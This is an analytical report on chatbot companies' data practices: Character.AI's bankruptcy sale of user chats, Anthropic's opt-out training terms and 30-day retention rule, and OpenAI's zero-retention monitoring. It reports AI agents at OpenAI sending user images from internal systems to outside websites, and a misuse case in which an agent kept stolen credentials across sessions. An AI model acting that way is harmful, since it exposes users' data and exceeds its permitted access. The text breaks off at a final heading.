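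Shazeer presented the product as entertainment, an industry he put at about $2 trillion a year. The investors also saw it as a source of training data. When a16z announced its investment, it argued that companies able to feed user engagement back into their models would be among the biggest winners in AI. Four years earlier, the firm had questioned the competitive advantage of holding data in "The Empty Promise of Data Moats".

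Character.AI trained on its users' conversations, according to a company disclosure cited by Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company failed to obtain verifiable parental consent for children under 13, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. If the allegation is true, a missing safeguard gave the company data it had no right to. The safeguard may still have been missing for reasons other than wanting the data, such as age checks putting off customers or nobody having made them a priority.

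The founders and their technology were worth far more than the platform. In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, and rehired both founders and some of the researchers. The remaining company later stopped building its own foundation models. It adapted open-weight models with post-training instead, according to a declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). User conversations could still help with post-training, but they were no longer used to improve a model the company had built from scratch.

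### The lawsuits and the end of open-ended chat for minors

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life. As Jones recounts, she alleged that a chatbot had manipulated him into a sexually exploitative relationship and strengthened his suicidal thoughts. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least seven families have sued over suicides or other harm to users' mental health. Character.AI settled several of the cases in early 2026, and the court dismissed Garcia's case in October after a settlement.

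Character.AI added protections in stages. In late 2024 it introduced a more restrictive model for under-18s and a notice that appeared after an hour of continuous use. Neither stopped teenagers from having long, intimate conversations with the characters. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and it did so the following month, after a period of daily time limits. Teenagers could still use the characters for other things, such as making videos and stories. In a statement quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were more conservative than those of its peers. In 2026 it announced closer monitoring of conversations and better help for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

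About 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million US accounts belong to registered minors, so the ban affected roughly a tenth of its US users. The true share may have been higher, because children can enter a false date of birth. By Chai's formula, losing a tenth of the training data would have made very little difference to the chatbot's quality. The company's greater loss was teenagers' attention, because it no longer offered them the product they had come for.

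Usage did fall, though the available figures are inconsistent. Karandeep Anand, chief executive before Adams, said the platform had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it. In October 2026 the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, counted 12 million monthly users, who averaged two hours a day. The states' attorneys general still cited more than 20 million that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), perhaps from older records.

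If the Trustee's figures are right, the number of users fell by about 40% while the average time spent rose by 60%. Assuming the same share of monthly users visits on any given day, total time on the platform fell by only about 4%. The casual users may have left while the most attached ones stayed. A company that trains on conversations would then have kept most of its data, but more of it would come from heavy users, who are the most likely to be dependent on the product.

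The ban can't explain the whole decline. Minors made up about a tenth of registered US accounts, and the drop was four times that share. Over the same period, the company introduced advertising and moved to cheaper computing. Disney had also demanded in September 2025 that the company stop using Disney's characters without permission. Any of these could have driven adults away.

### Why the company went bankrupt

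Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. The accounts point mainly to the cost of computing, so the bankruptcy does not prove that either safety or neglecting it ruins a companion company.

From January to August 2026, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing power, or about $7 million a month. Its total monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. By August it was losing $8–9 million a month, or $8–9 a year for each of its 12 million monthly users. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that the company acknowledged in its filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs.

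The margin *m* was therefore negative, as it seems to have been at Cursor, and losing an average user may have saved Character.AI money. The ban on minors removed a group of users who had been a source of lawsuits and probably generated little revenue, at a time when the company could not afford to serve the users it had. Protecting teenagers, avoiding liability and saving money were all reasons to ban minors. If the company also had a strong wish for training data, it did not outweigh these reasons.

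### The sale of the chats

The platform's main remaining asset was its users and what they had written. People talk with the same character for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would also take on some liabilities. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge approved the offer as the lead bid on condition that the company name the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

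Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale. The chats included sexual exchanges with children, as well as conversations about suicide and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists or doctors. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that the sale would also include users' profiles, their IP addresses, and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. Safety monitoring had thus produced some of the most sensitive records in the sale, and users have reason to fear such monitoring if a later owner can buy the results.

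It is disputed whether the company had promised not to sell the chats. Its privacy policy said that it did not sell personal information for money, but also allowed the company to transfer that information if the business changed hands. The company had updated the policy in July 2026, while it was looking for a buyer. The Trustee called the policy "ambiguous". When a user asked, a Character.AI chatbot replied that it would share nothing from the conversation without the user's consent.

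The contract for the $10 million bid gave users little protection. It required a court order transferring the chats without fresh consent and freeing the buyer from liability for past conversations, Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The contract did not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after the sale. The buyer would receive the value of the data, *v*, without the part of the expected harm, *H*, arising from past conversations. The chats could therefore be worth more to a new owner than to the company that had faced the lawsuits. The Consumer Federation of America warned the court that advertising firms and data brokers might exploit the chats, according to Rijo (2026) in *What the therapist bot heard*.

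Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a higher bid and somewhat different terms. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The company says the buyer will keep the platform running and uphold its safety and privacy standards. Users' accounts, characters and chat histories will transfer with the platform, except those of under-18s. The sale still needs court approval.

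### What the price says about the data

The winning bid comes to about $1.70 for each of the 19 million US accounts that do not belong to registered minors, and less per account if accounts in other countries are included. The price also covers the brand, the apps, the AI models and dozens of contracts for servers and other infrastructure, so at first sight the chats were worth very little.

But the chats could be worth more than the purchase price, because the buyer is also acquiring a business that loses money. The price should equal the value of the data and other assets, minus the losses and liabilities the buyer expects to take on. If the buyer expected to lose another $20 million before the platform broke even, it must have valued the assets at about $52 million. Even if the chats accounted for all of that, they would be worth about $2.75 per adult US account.

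Other sales give a rough idea of how buyers value data and technology. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) notes that this deal excludes the app and the chats, so at least one buyer saw considerable value in the company without them. Google offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to train models, which is closer to a price for training data alone. The genetic testing company 23andMe sold for $305 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025), largely for its customers' DNA data, which is harder to replace than conversations with invented characters.

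The bid rose from $10 million to more than $32 million even though the final terms excluded minors' data. Competition from another bidder, Immersive Holdings, probably explains much of the increase. Still, the buyer was evidently willing to do without minors' chats, which the states' objections had made a legal risk.

It is also unclear whether the buyer wants the chats for training. Character.AI says that the deal is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer" and that the histories are moving so that people can continue their conversations. This is plausible, because someone who has spent a year with a character would have little reason to stay if the character forgot everything. If so, the chats would be valuable mainly for within-user learning, which helps keep existing customers. A buyer could want them for both purposes, and the auction's single price doesn't show how much each was worth.

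### Laws and inquiries

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they refer users to crisis services.

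The reminder is a direct but mild limit on conversation length. Character.AI's users spend an average of about two hours a day on the platform, so most people with similar habits would never reach the three-hour mark. An early draft of the law also restricted unpredictable rewards designed to increase engagement, but legislators removed that provision. The law lets companies train on adults' conversations and choose the responses that keep adults talking, as Chai did.

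In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, how they make money from engagement and what they do with the information people disclose in conversations. The FTC opened the inquiry as a study of the industry, so it does not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

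Orders to destroy models could have a stronger effect on the data motive. In 2022 the FTC made WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo delete data they had collected from children under 13, along with any models or algorithms built with it. It had imposed a similar order on the photo app Everalbum over biometric data. By Chai's formula, adding minors' conversations to the training data might lengthen chats by half a percentage point. A company that risked losing its whole model for that gain would do better to leave those conversations out.

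In Character.AI's case, the attorneys general asked the court to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data, and the models trained on them, from the sale. The December terms meet only part of that request. They exclude under-18s' accounts and chats, but the buyer gets the AI models, and deleting a conversation does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Jones argued that the court should first review the company's records of where each model's training data came from. The court appointed no outside expert on the models, but the US Trustee appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman in November. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and Character.AI expects to complete it by about the end of the month.

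## Consumer data terms: Anthropic's 2025 decision to train on chats

Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on most people's conversations with Claude unless they agreed. It then asked every consumer to choose whether to allow training, with the setting turned on by default. The change did not loosen any limit on what Claude will help with, but it gave Anthropic access to far more user data, so the company has more to lose if its safety rules drive people away.

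### How the terms changed

In an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic promised not to train on users' prompts or Claude's responses unless the conversation was flagged for safety review, the user reported the material or sent it as feedback, or the user had opted in. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) called this an "opt-in" approach.

Anthropic announced the new terms on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). They covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions in Claude Code, but not business, government or education customers or the API. Anthropic would keep new chats for five years if a user allowed training, while the limit for everyone else remained 30 days.

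New users chose a setting when they signed up. Existing users saw a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training, which was set to "On", according to the news report *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. Anthropic moved the deadline for choosing from 28 September to 8 October. After that, users had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

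The terms excluded old conversations from training unless the user resumed them. Resuming last winter's chat about a broken boiler, for example, could add its earlier messages to the training data along with the new ones.

In *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, its log of changes, Anthropic says it may use chats "if you choose to allow us to". But according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, the policy in June 2026 allowed Anthropic to train on chats "unless you opt out". Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, also classed the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic did ask every user rather than quietly changing the policy, but anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading the pop-up had agreed to training.

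The terms have since become somewhat better for users. In October 2025, turning the switch off stopped Anthropic from training on new chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, turning it off now also keeps earlier chats out of future training. The company says it de-identifies the training data it stores, and it does not train on incognito chats with Claude. It can't remove a conversation from a model it has already trained, or from a training run in progress.

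### Whether the data is for safety

Anthropic said it made the change because the data would improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make the company's systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats. If the data does improve detection, collecting more of it may make a company safer as well as more competitive.

An invented example shows where the new data would help. Suppose a detector checks a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 900 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, or 9,990. If reviewers label all the flagged conversations, Anthropic can learn from the false alarms, but the old policy's exception for flagged chats already allowed that.

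The old policy did not give Anthropic the 100 harmful conversations that the detector missed, which are somewhere among the roughly 989,000 it did not flag. A large collection of ordinary chats gives Anthropic more chances to find such cases and lets it check a new detector against normal use. The chats therefore do have a safety benefit, but it probably comes more from finding missed abuse than from reducing false alarms, unless reviewers label only a small part of what the detector flags.

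People who run scams also have good reason to turn off the setting that lets Anthropic train on their chats. The chats that users allow it to use for training will come disproportionately from people with nothing to hide, so they will represent harmless use better than abuse.

Anthropic did not need the new terms to monitor consumers. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, which mainly concerns business customers, notes that Anthropic already kept consumers' prompts and answers for safety purposes. It is also not obvious that safety requires five years of storage, since Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years. Their greater sensitivity may explain the shorter limit, and Anthropic keeps the safety scores attached to them for up to seven years.

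The clearest sign of a commercial purpose is that a single switch lets Anthropic use chats to train both its safety systems and Claude. Anthropic could have asked about each use separately, and some users would probably have agreed to the first and refused the second. Instead, a user who wants to help catch scammers must also help improve the product.

Even the safety benefit has commercial value, because a detector with fewer false alarms annoys fewer customers. It is still a safety benefit, but we can't tell from Anthropic's mention of safety which purpose mattered more to the company.

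A desire for data explains the change better than one for immediate revenue. Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of advertising, so it earns nothing directly from people on the free plan, but it can train on their chats. The change also covered paying subscribers, and Anthropic risked losing some of them to get the data. eMarketer reported that some Reddit users were reconsidering Anthropic and found the five-year storage heavy-handed. GitHub took a similar risk when it began training on the sessions of paying Copilot users.

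In 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 with much stricter filters for biology and cybersecurity. If more data made a company less careful, Anthropic's rules should have become looser after October 2025. The stricter filters are weak evidence against this effect, because more capable models are also more dangerous, and Anthropic might have been stricter still without the new data. But any pressure from the data did not prevent a large and unpopular increase in caution.

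### What other companies do

The change brought Anthropic into line with its competitors. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) read 28 policies, help pages and notices from six US developers. They coded each document by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second person checked the coding. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default.

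The table gives the position in May 2025, except that Anthropic's row reflects the change announced in August.

| Company | Trains on chats by default | Way to opt out | How long it keeps ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently | Not specified | No fixed limit |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows training |
| Google | Yes | Yes, but not clearly explained | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 or 36 |
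| Meta | Yes | Not specified | No fixed limit |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Limited period |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No fixed limit |

The study did not cover xAI, the developer of Grok. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) includes Grok among the chatbots that collect conversations to improve their answers.

Every company also seemed to keep some chats for longer than its usual period, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Google, for example, keeps human-reviewed chats for three years, after disconnecting them from the user's account. Google and OpenAI disclose that people may read chats as part of training, and both warn users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Contract workers for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information that identified users.

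Companies differ in how they treat minors' data. Microsoft lets teenagers use its chatbot but says it does not train on their conversations, while Google trains on them only if the teenager opts in. Anthropic bars under-18s, but at the time of the study it did not check ages at sign-up. Since July 2026 its policy has allowed it to ask users to confirm their age. Microsoft's rule shows that a company can want to keep teenagers as customers without training on what they write.

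King and colleagues argue that developers' need for text gives them a reason to collect more from their own customers than privacy principles would allow. Their comparison is consistent with this, since businesses, which have lawyers and more bargaining power, generally get by default the protection that consumers have to look for. But the study is about what companies reserve the right to do. Many policies say only that a company "may" use chats, and don't show how much chat data ends up in a model. King told ABC News (*AI chatbots and privacy*, 2026) that outsiders still don't know what companies remove from chats before training.

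### How much a default is worth

No company seems to have published the share of its users who opt out, so the default's effect on the supply of data can only be guessed. A rough calculation suggests it could be very large.

If 20% of users would turn training on themselves and 80% would leave it on by default, changing the default gives the company four times as much data. If the value of data grows with the logarithm of its quantity, as in the earlier calculation, the gain is *k* × ln 4, or about 1.39*k*. A strict filter that drove away 0.5% of users would reduce the data's value by about 0.005*k*, so the gain from the default is about 280 times the loss from the filter. If the two shares were 40% and 60%, the gain would still be about 80 times the loss.

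A company that wants more data can therefore get it far more effectively by changing a setting than by relaxing its safety rules, and most users will notice no difference in the product. In this model, the change also doesn't necessarily increase the pressure to relax safety measures. The loss from 0.5% of users leaving is 0.005*k* whether the company trains on the chats of 20% of its users or 80%. A company that had no consumer data before the change would face a new pressure, but Anthropic already had some data from feedback and from people who opted in.

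Opting out also works only if the setting stays off. In September 2026, users on the forum Hacker News reported that ChatGPT's training setting had turned back on, in some cases after an app update or a change of plan. Others, including several in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) found no evidence that OpenAI had done this deliberately, and a software fault could explain the conflicting reports. OpenAI said it respects users' choices but did not explain the reports.

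During the same episode, some people feared they had to opt out twice, by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" in the ChatGPT app and by submitting a request through OpenAI's privacy website. OpenAI's Thomas Sottiaux replied that either was enough, which matches the company's documentation. But users who aren't sure what a setting does are more likely to leave it alone, which supplies OpenAI with data.

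### What companies pay for shared data

These defaults don't cover business customers, so developers have to offer businesses something in return for their data, and those offers give a rough idea of what the data is worth to developers.

In December 2024, OpenAI began offering free daily tokens to API customers who agreed to share their prompts and outputs. According to OpenAI's *Good News! Extended*, a customer could get up to a million tokens a day on the larger models and ten million on the smaller ones. Customers in the two lowest usage tiers got a quarter of that. OpenAI had planned to end the offer in April 2025 but extended it, and later versions included GPT-5. In September 2026, OpenAI still described the programme on a help page.

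One of the larger models was GPT-4o. *OpenAI's $2M Token Deal*, an article on start-up credits, lists GPT-4o's price as $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A customer who uses two input tokens for each output token would pay an average of $5 per million, so the free allowance would be worth $5 a day, or about $1,800 a year.

OpenAI can pay much less for each token it receives, because sharing applies to all traffic in the projects a customer enrols, including traffic beyond the free allowance. A customer that sends ten million tokens a day to GPT-4o gets one million free and shares all ten million, which works out at $0.50 per million tokens shared. Providing the free tokens also costs OpenAI less than the list price, and some customers would not have bought them anyway. The offer may be partly a way to attract developers.

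Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a similar offer for programming data. An organisation can let Anthropic train on its Claude Code sessions and keep them for up to two years. The setting applies to everyone in the organisation, and Anthropic keeps data it has already received even if the organisation leaves. In 2025, participants could claim a 30% discount. Anthropic's listed reductions included $1.125 per million tokens for one category of use and $0.09 for cached text, which the model has already processed and can reuse. The smaller reduction for cached text makes sense because a coding agent rereads the same files many times, and repeated files add very little to the next model's training.

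Someone whose chats come to 5,000 tokens a day produces about 1.8 million tokens a year. At OpenAI's implied prices of $0.50 to $5 per million, that data would be worth between about $1 and $9, compared with the $10 a year assumed for each user's data (*v*) in the earlier example. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year before costs, so losing a paying user would cost the company much more in revenue than in data. For a free user, the data may be worth more than anything else the company gets.

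Consumer chats could be worth more than this, because they come with thumbs-up clicks and other signals that API traffic often lacks, or less, because companies already have so many of them. The discounts are still some of the best evidence that developers want usage data for its own sake, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave up revenue from businesses to get it. The discounts also show that a company can buy data openly instead of relaxing a safety measure to keep it.

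### What it costs to keep conversations

After five years of collection, Anthropic will hold about 60 times as many days of chats from a participating user as it would under a 30-day limit, so it will have more data to protect. Removing names and account details reduces the harm a leak could do, but people may still be recognisable from what they wrote.

Courts can also prevent a company from deleting data, though a company that stores little has less to hand over. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright case. The order applied even to chats that users had deleted and to users who had opted out of training. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention, and OpenAI's duty to keep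 new chats ended that September.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a leak that affected only people who had left the training setting on. Its AI agents had sent data, including 53 images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT, from internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The agents posted the images as unlisted links on image-hosting sites, and OpenAI has had most of them removed. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, called the leak the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

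OpenAI removes account details from data before training and filters out names, contact details and account numbers. As a result, it can't link the 53 leaked images to the accounts they came from, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026). The precaution that protects users' identities probably also prevents OpenAI from telling the people affected. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people.

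The leak involved fifty-three images, a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But it exposed a risk that ordinary data security may not cover, because the agents already had access to the training data as part of their work. Keeping such data where agents can access it could become riskier as they become more capable.

The most expensive possible outcome is an order to delete a model, like those the FTC gave WW International and Everalbum. King and colleagues counted three such orders at the time of writing, none against a large developer of language models. Even a small chance of one could matter. If replacing a model would cost $2 billion and leaving out data with doubtful consent would cost $10 million, a company would save money on average by leaving the data out once the chance of a deletion order exceeded 0.5%. This gives developers a reason to ask for consent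 clearly, as well as to get as much of it as they can.

It is unclear whether any of these problems have led people to withdraw their consent. The image leak gave ChatGPT users a concrete reason to opt out, and within four days both James and Barrett had published instructions for doing so. Without opt-out rates from before and after, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many people followed them. Users who worry about privacy can also turn off training and keep using ChatGPT. OpenAI then loses their data but keeps them as customers, and loosening its safety rules would not get the data back.

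## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anyone who used it, or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for vetted organisations, had to agree to have their prompts and Claude's answers stored for 30 days. This applied even to businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) contracts. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. Within three months Anthropic let eligible customers use it without storage, while it built a system that would keep the data under the customers' control.

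### Why Anthropic wanted to store the text

Under a ZDR contract, Anthropic's software checks each request as it arrives. Anthropic kept the results of these checks, but stored the text only to comply with the law or to combat misuse. Checking each request as it arrives can catch one that is dangerous on its own, but works much less well when someone spreads misuse over many requests that each look ordinary. Anthropic's examples of such misuse were state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and repeated attempts to defeat Claude's safeguards.

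Suppose three kinds of request are harmless alone but suspicious together, and 5% of innocent accounts make each kind in a given month. If the kinds are unrelated, a company that flags any one of them will flag about 14,000 of every 100,000 innocent accounts. A company that can look back over the month and flag only accounts that made all three will flag about 13. But the kinds may well be related, since a corporate security team could make all three in a normal week. Someone therefore still has to check the flagged accounts.

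A company could protect privacy better by storing only a label for each request and discarding the text. But it would have to know in advance which labels would matter, and it could not go back to the text when it learned of a new kind of misuse.

Monitoring can also protect the customer. If a thief steals a business's password or API key, the thief's requests look like the business's own. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's report on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic caught several attacks through compromised accounts only by looking across many requests over time. According to the blog, this is a standard reason to keep logs in any security programme.

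The rule changed retention only for organisations with ZDR, because Anthropic already stored conversations from consumer plans and from its chat product for businesses. Anthropic approves organisations for ZDR individually. They are unlikely to be attackers themselves, but the banks and software companies among them are attractive targets for theft.

The public evidence of misuse comes from models the rule does not cover. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) run from December 2025 to August 2026, and all involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which it said had safeguards that greatly reduced their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one of the cases, an operation against about 50 organisations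 in which an AI agent kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Misuse across sessions therefore does happen, but Anthropic still offered zero data retention on the models where it had found it. The rule was a precaution against what a more capable model might do.

### What the rule required

Customers could keep ZDR for everything except the new models. A business that bought directly from Anthropic could turn on storage in one workspace and leave it off in the others. Anthropic then held that workspace's data. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the data stayed in the cloud provider's environment.

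Anthropic's employees could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations using software that prevented copying and recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it belonged to a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Over Data Retention* (Kanchwala, 2026). The company promised not to train new Claude models on the stored data or use it for purposes unrelated to safety.

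### Businesses that stayed away

Microsoft sold Fable 5 to its customers but told its own employees not to use it. The Verge first reported the restriction, which removed Fable 5 from the internal version of GitHub Copilot while Microsoft's lawyers examined the storage terms. Employees could still use other Claude models because those remained under zero data retention. Anthropic therefore kept Microsoft as a customer and lost only its employees' use of the newer model.

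*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (DeepLearning.AI) reports that many businesses turned down Fable 5, and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on it because doing so would have exposed the foundation's private questions. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a Claude user whose legal team had refused to approve the model.

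Anthropic's 30-day retention rule creates difficulties for regulated companies from the first day their data is stored. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a bank that lets another company store its data has to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy its own rules on sensitive material. Many firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. These firms objected less to having flagged conversations reviewed than to having someone who works for Anthropic review them.

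Some customers supported the rule. A copy of Anthropic's launch-day help page in Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* includes endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. Anthropic chose these endorsements, so they are weak evidence of what customers in general thought. When Anthropic announced the replacement in September, Stripe said the new system would let it use the models while keeping the logs in its own cloud account, so even a supporter of the rule apparently preferred to hold the data itself.

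Neither Anthropic nor its customers seem to have published a figure for lost or delayed sales. Usage data would be hard to interpret anyway, because Fable 5 was offline for about 19 of the 84 days between its launch and the exemption for eligible customers. JetStream's *AI Advisory* (2026) records that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone on 12 June, after the US government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

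In June, Anthropic said that the rule "carries real costs" with customers but helped it study and counter attempts to get around its safeguards. In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it wrote that the rule would be unpopular and pose real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

### A competitor that kept zero retention

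OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule. On 19 August, it told eligible API customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would continue to offer ZDR on its most capable models. It alluded to companies that had required customers to accept data storage, and noted that this conflicted with many organisations' security obligations.

OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and wrote that its existing safety systems for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers checked each interaction separately. It was testing a remedy called Private Safety Processing with early customers. The text would stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems would scan it and send OpenAI the category and severity of a suspected problem, but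 not what anyone had written.

Until that system was ready, OpenAI preserved its ZDR customers' privacy but left a gap in its monitoring. Anthropic had closed the same gap but angered customers by doing so. Whether Anthropic's rule is worth keeping can depend on what competitors do, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Anthropic's ZDR customers bring in a margin of $500 million a year, and storing their data prevents $50 million of harm that Anthropic would otherwise pay for. If every developer requires storage, perhaps 2% of these customers stop using the strongest models. That costs Anthropic $10 million, so the rule is worth keeping. If one competitor offers ZDR and 20% of the customers switch to it, the rule costs Anthropic $100 million, which is more than it saves.

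### The retreat from Anthropic's servers

The day after OpenAI's post, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would let businesses keep the data themselves, and Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code, confirmed the plan, according to it-daily's *Response to customer criticism*. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers, including Salesforce. If the source is right, OpenAI's post did not prompt the redesign, though it may have hurried the announcement, and Anthropic was already designing a replacement when it defended the rule in its risk report a week earlier.

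On 1 September, Anthropic announced the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customers it had consulted included every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR. A public beta of EFS followed in November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported on the 23rd in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

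The arrangements changed as follows for an eligible business that buys directly from Anthropic and chooses all of EFS's privacy options:

| Stage | Who stores the text | Who scans it | Who reviews flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR on earlier models | Nobody, with exceptions for misuse and the law | Anthropic's software, one request at a time | Anthropic |
| 30-day rule, from 9 June | Anthropic | Anthropic's software, across requests | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
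| Interim ZDR, from 1 September | Nobody, with the same exceptions | Anthropic's software, one request at a time | Anthropic |
| EFS, from November | The customer, in its own cloud account | Anthropic's software, across requests | The customer's staff |

When EFS detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the report and can look up the conversations in its own storage. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the scans and the data never leaves the provider's environment. Support for Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service, was planned but not yet available when the beta opened.

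Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* still requires data to be stored for 30 days for organisations, unless Anthropic has told them they are eligible for ZDR. The rule now also applies to the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

EFS makes Claude somewhat less convenient to use. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers on EFS cannot submit new batches of requests for later processing or run Anthropic's hosted agents. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data.

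### Whether this is zero retention

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". When the plan first leaked, Popular AI, a newsletter that promotes running AI on one's own hardware, had argued that this would be custody rather than zero retention, because a copy of the text would still have to exist, wherever it was kept.

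Both descriptions are partly right. The new system does almost what ZDR did for a bank that mainly worries about another company holding its secrets, because Anthropic keeps no copy once the text reaches the bank's storage. But under the old contracts there was normally no stored text for a thief to steal or a court to demand, and now the customer has to protect 30 days of it. That may matter little to a firm that already logs its employees' use of AI, but a great deal to one that chose ZDR so that no record would exist.

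In comparing the two companies' designs, DeepLearning.AI raised a different objection, which also applies to OpenAI. Even if no employee can see the text, the company's systems can, because software has to decrypt the text to scan it. DeepLearning.AI also criticised both companies for not publishing an independent audit or the exact criteria for flagging a conversation. Customers therefore have to trust designs that they could not fully inspect when the companies announced them.

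Anthropic's terms also leave it unclear whether the company can keep flagged text under EFS. They allow it to keep such text for up to two years even when a customer has ZDR, but Pogorelec reports that under EFS neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after the transfer, and that their staff cannot review the text. If the ZDR exception also covers EFS, customers get less protection than Anthropic's announcement suggests, and those with secrets to protect would want this settled in the contract.

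### What happened to detection

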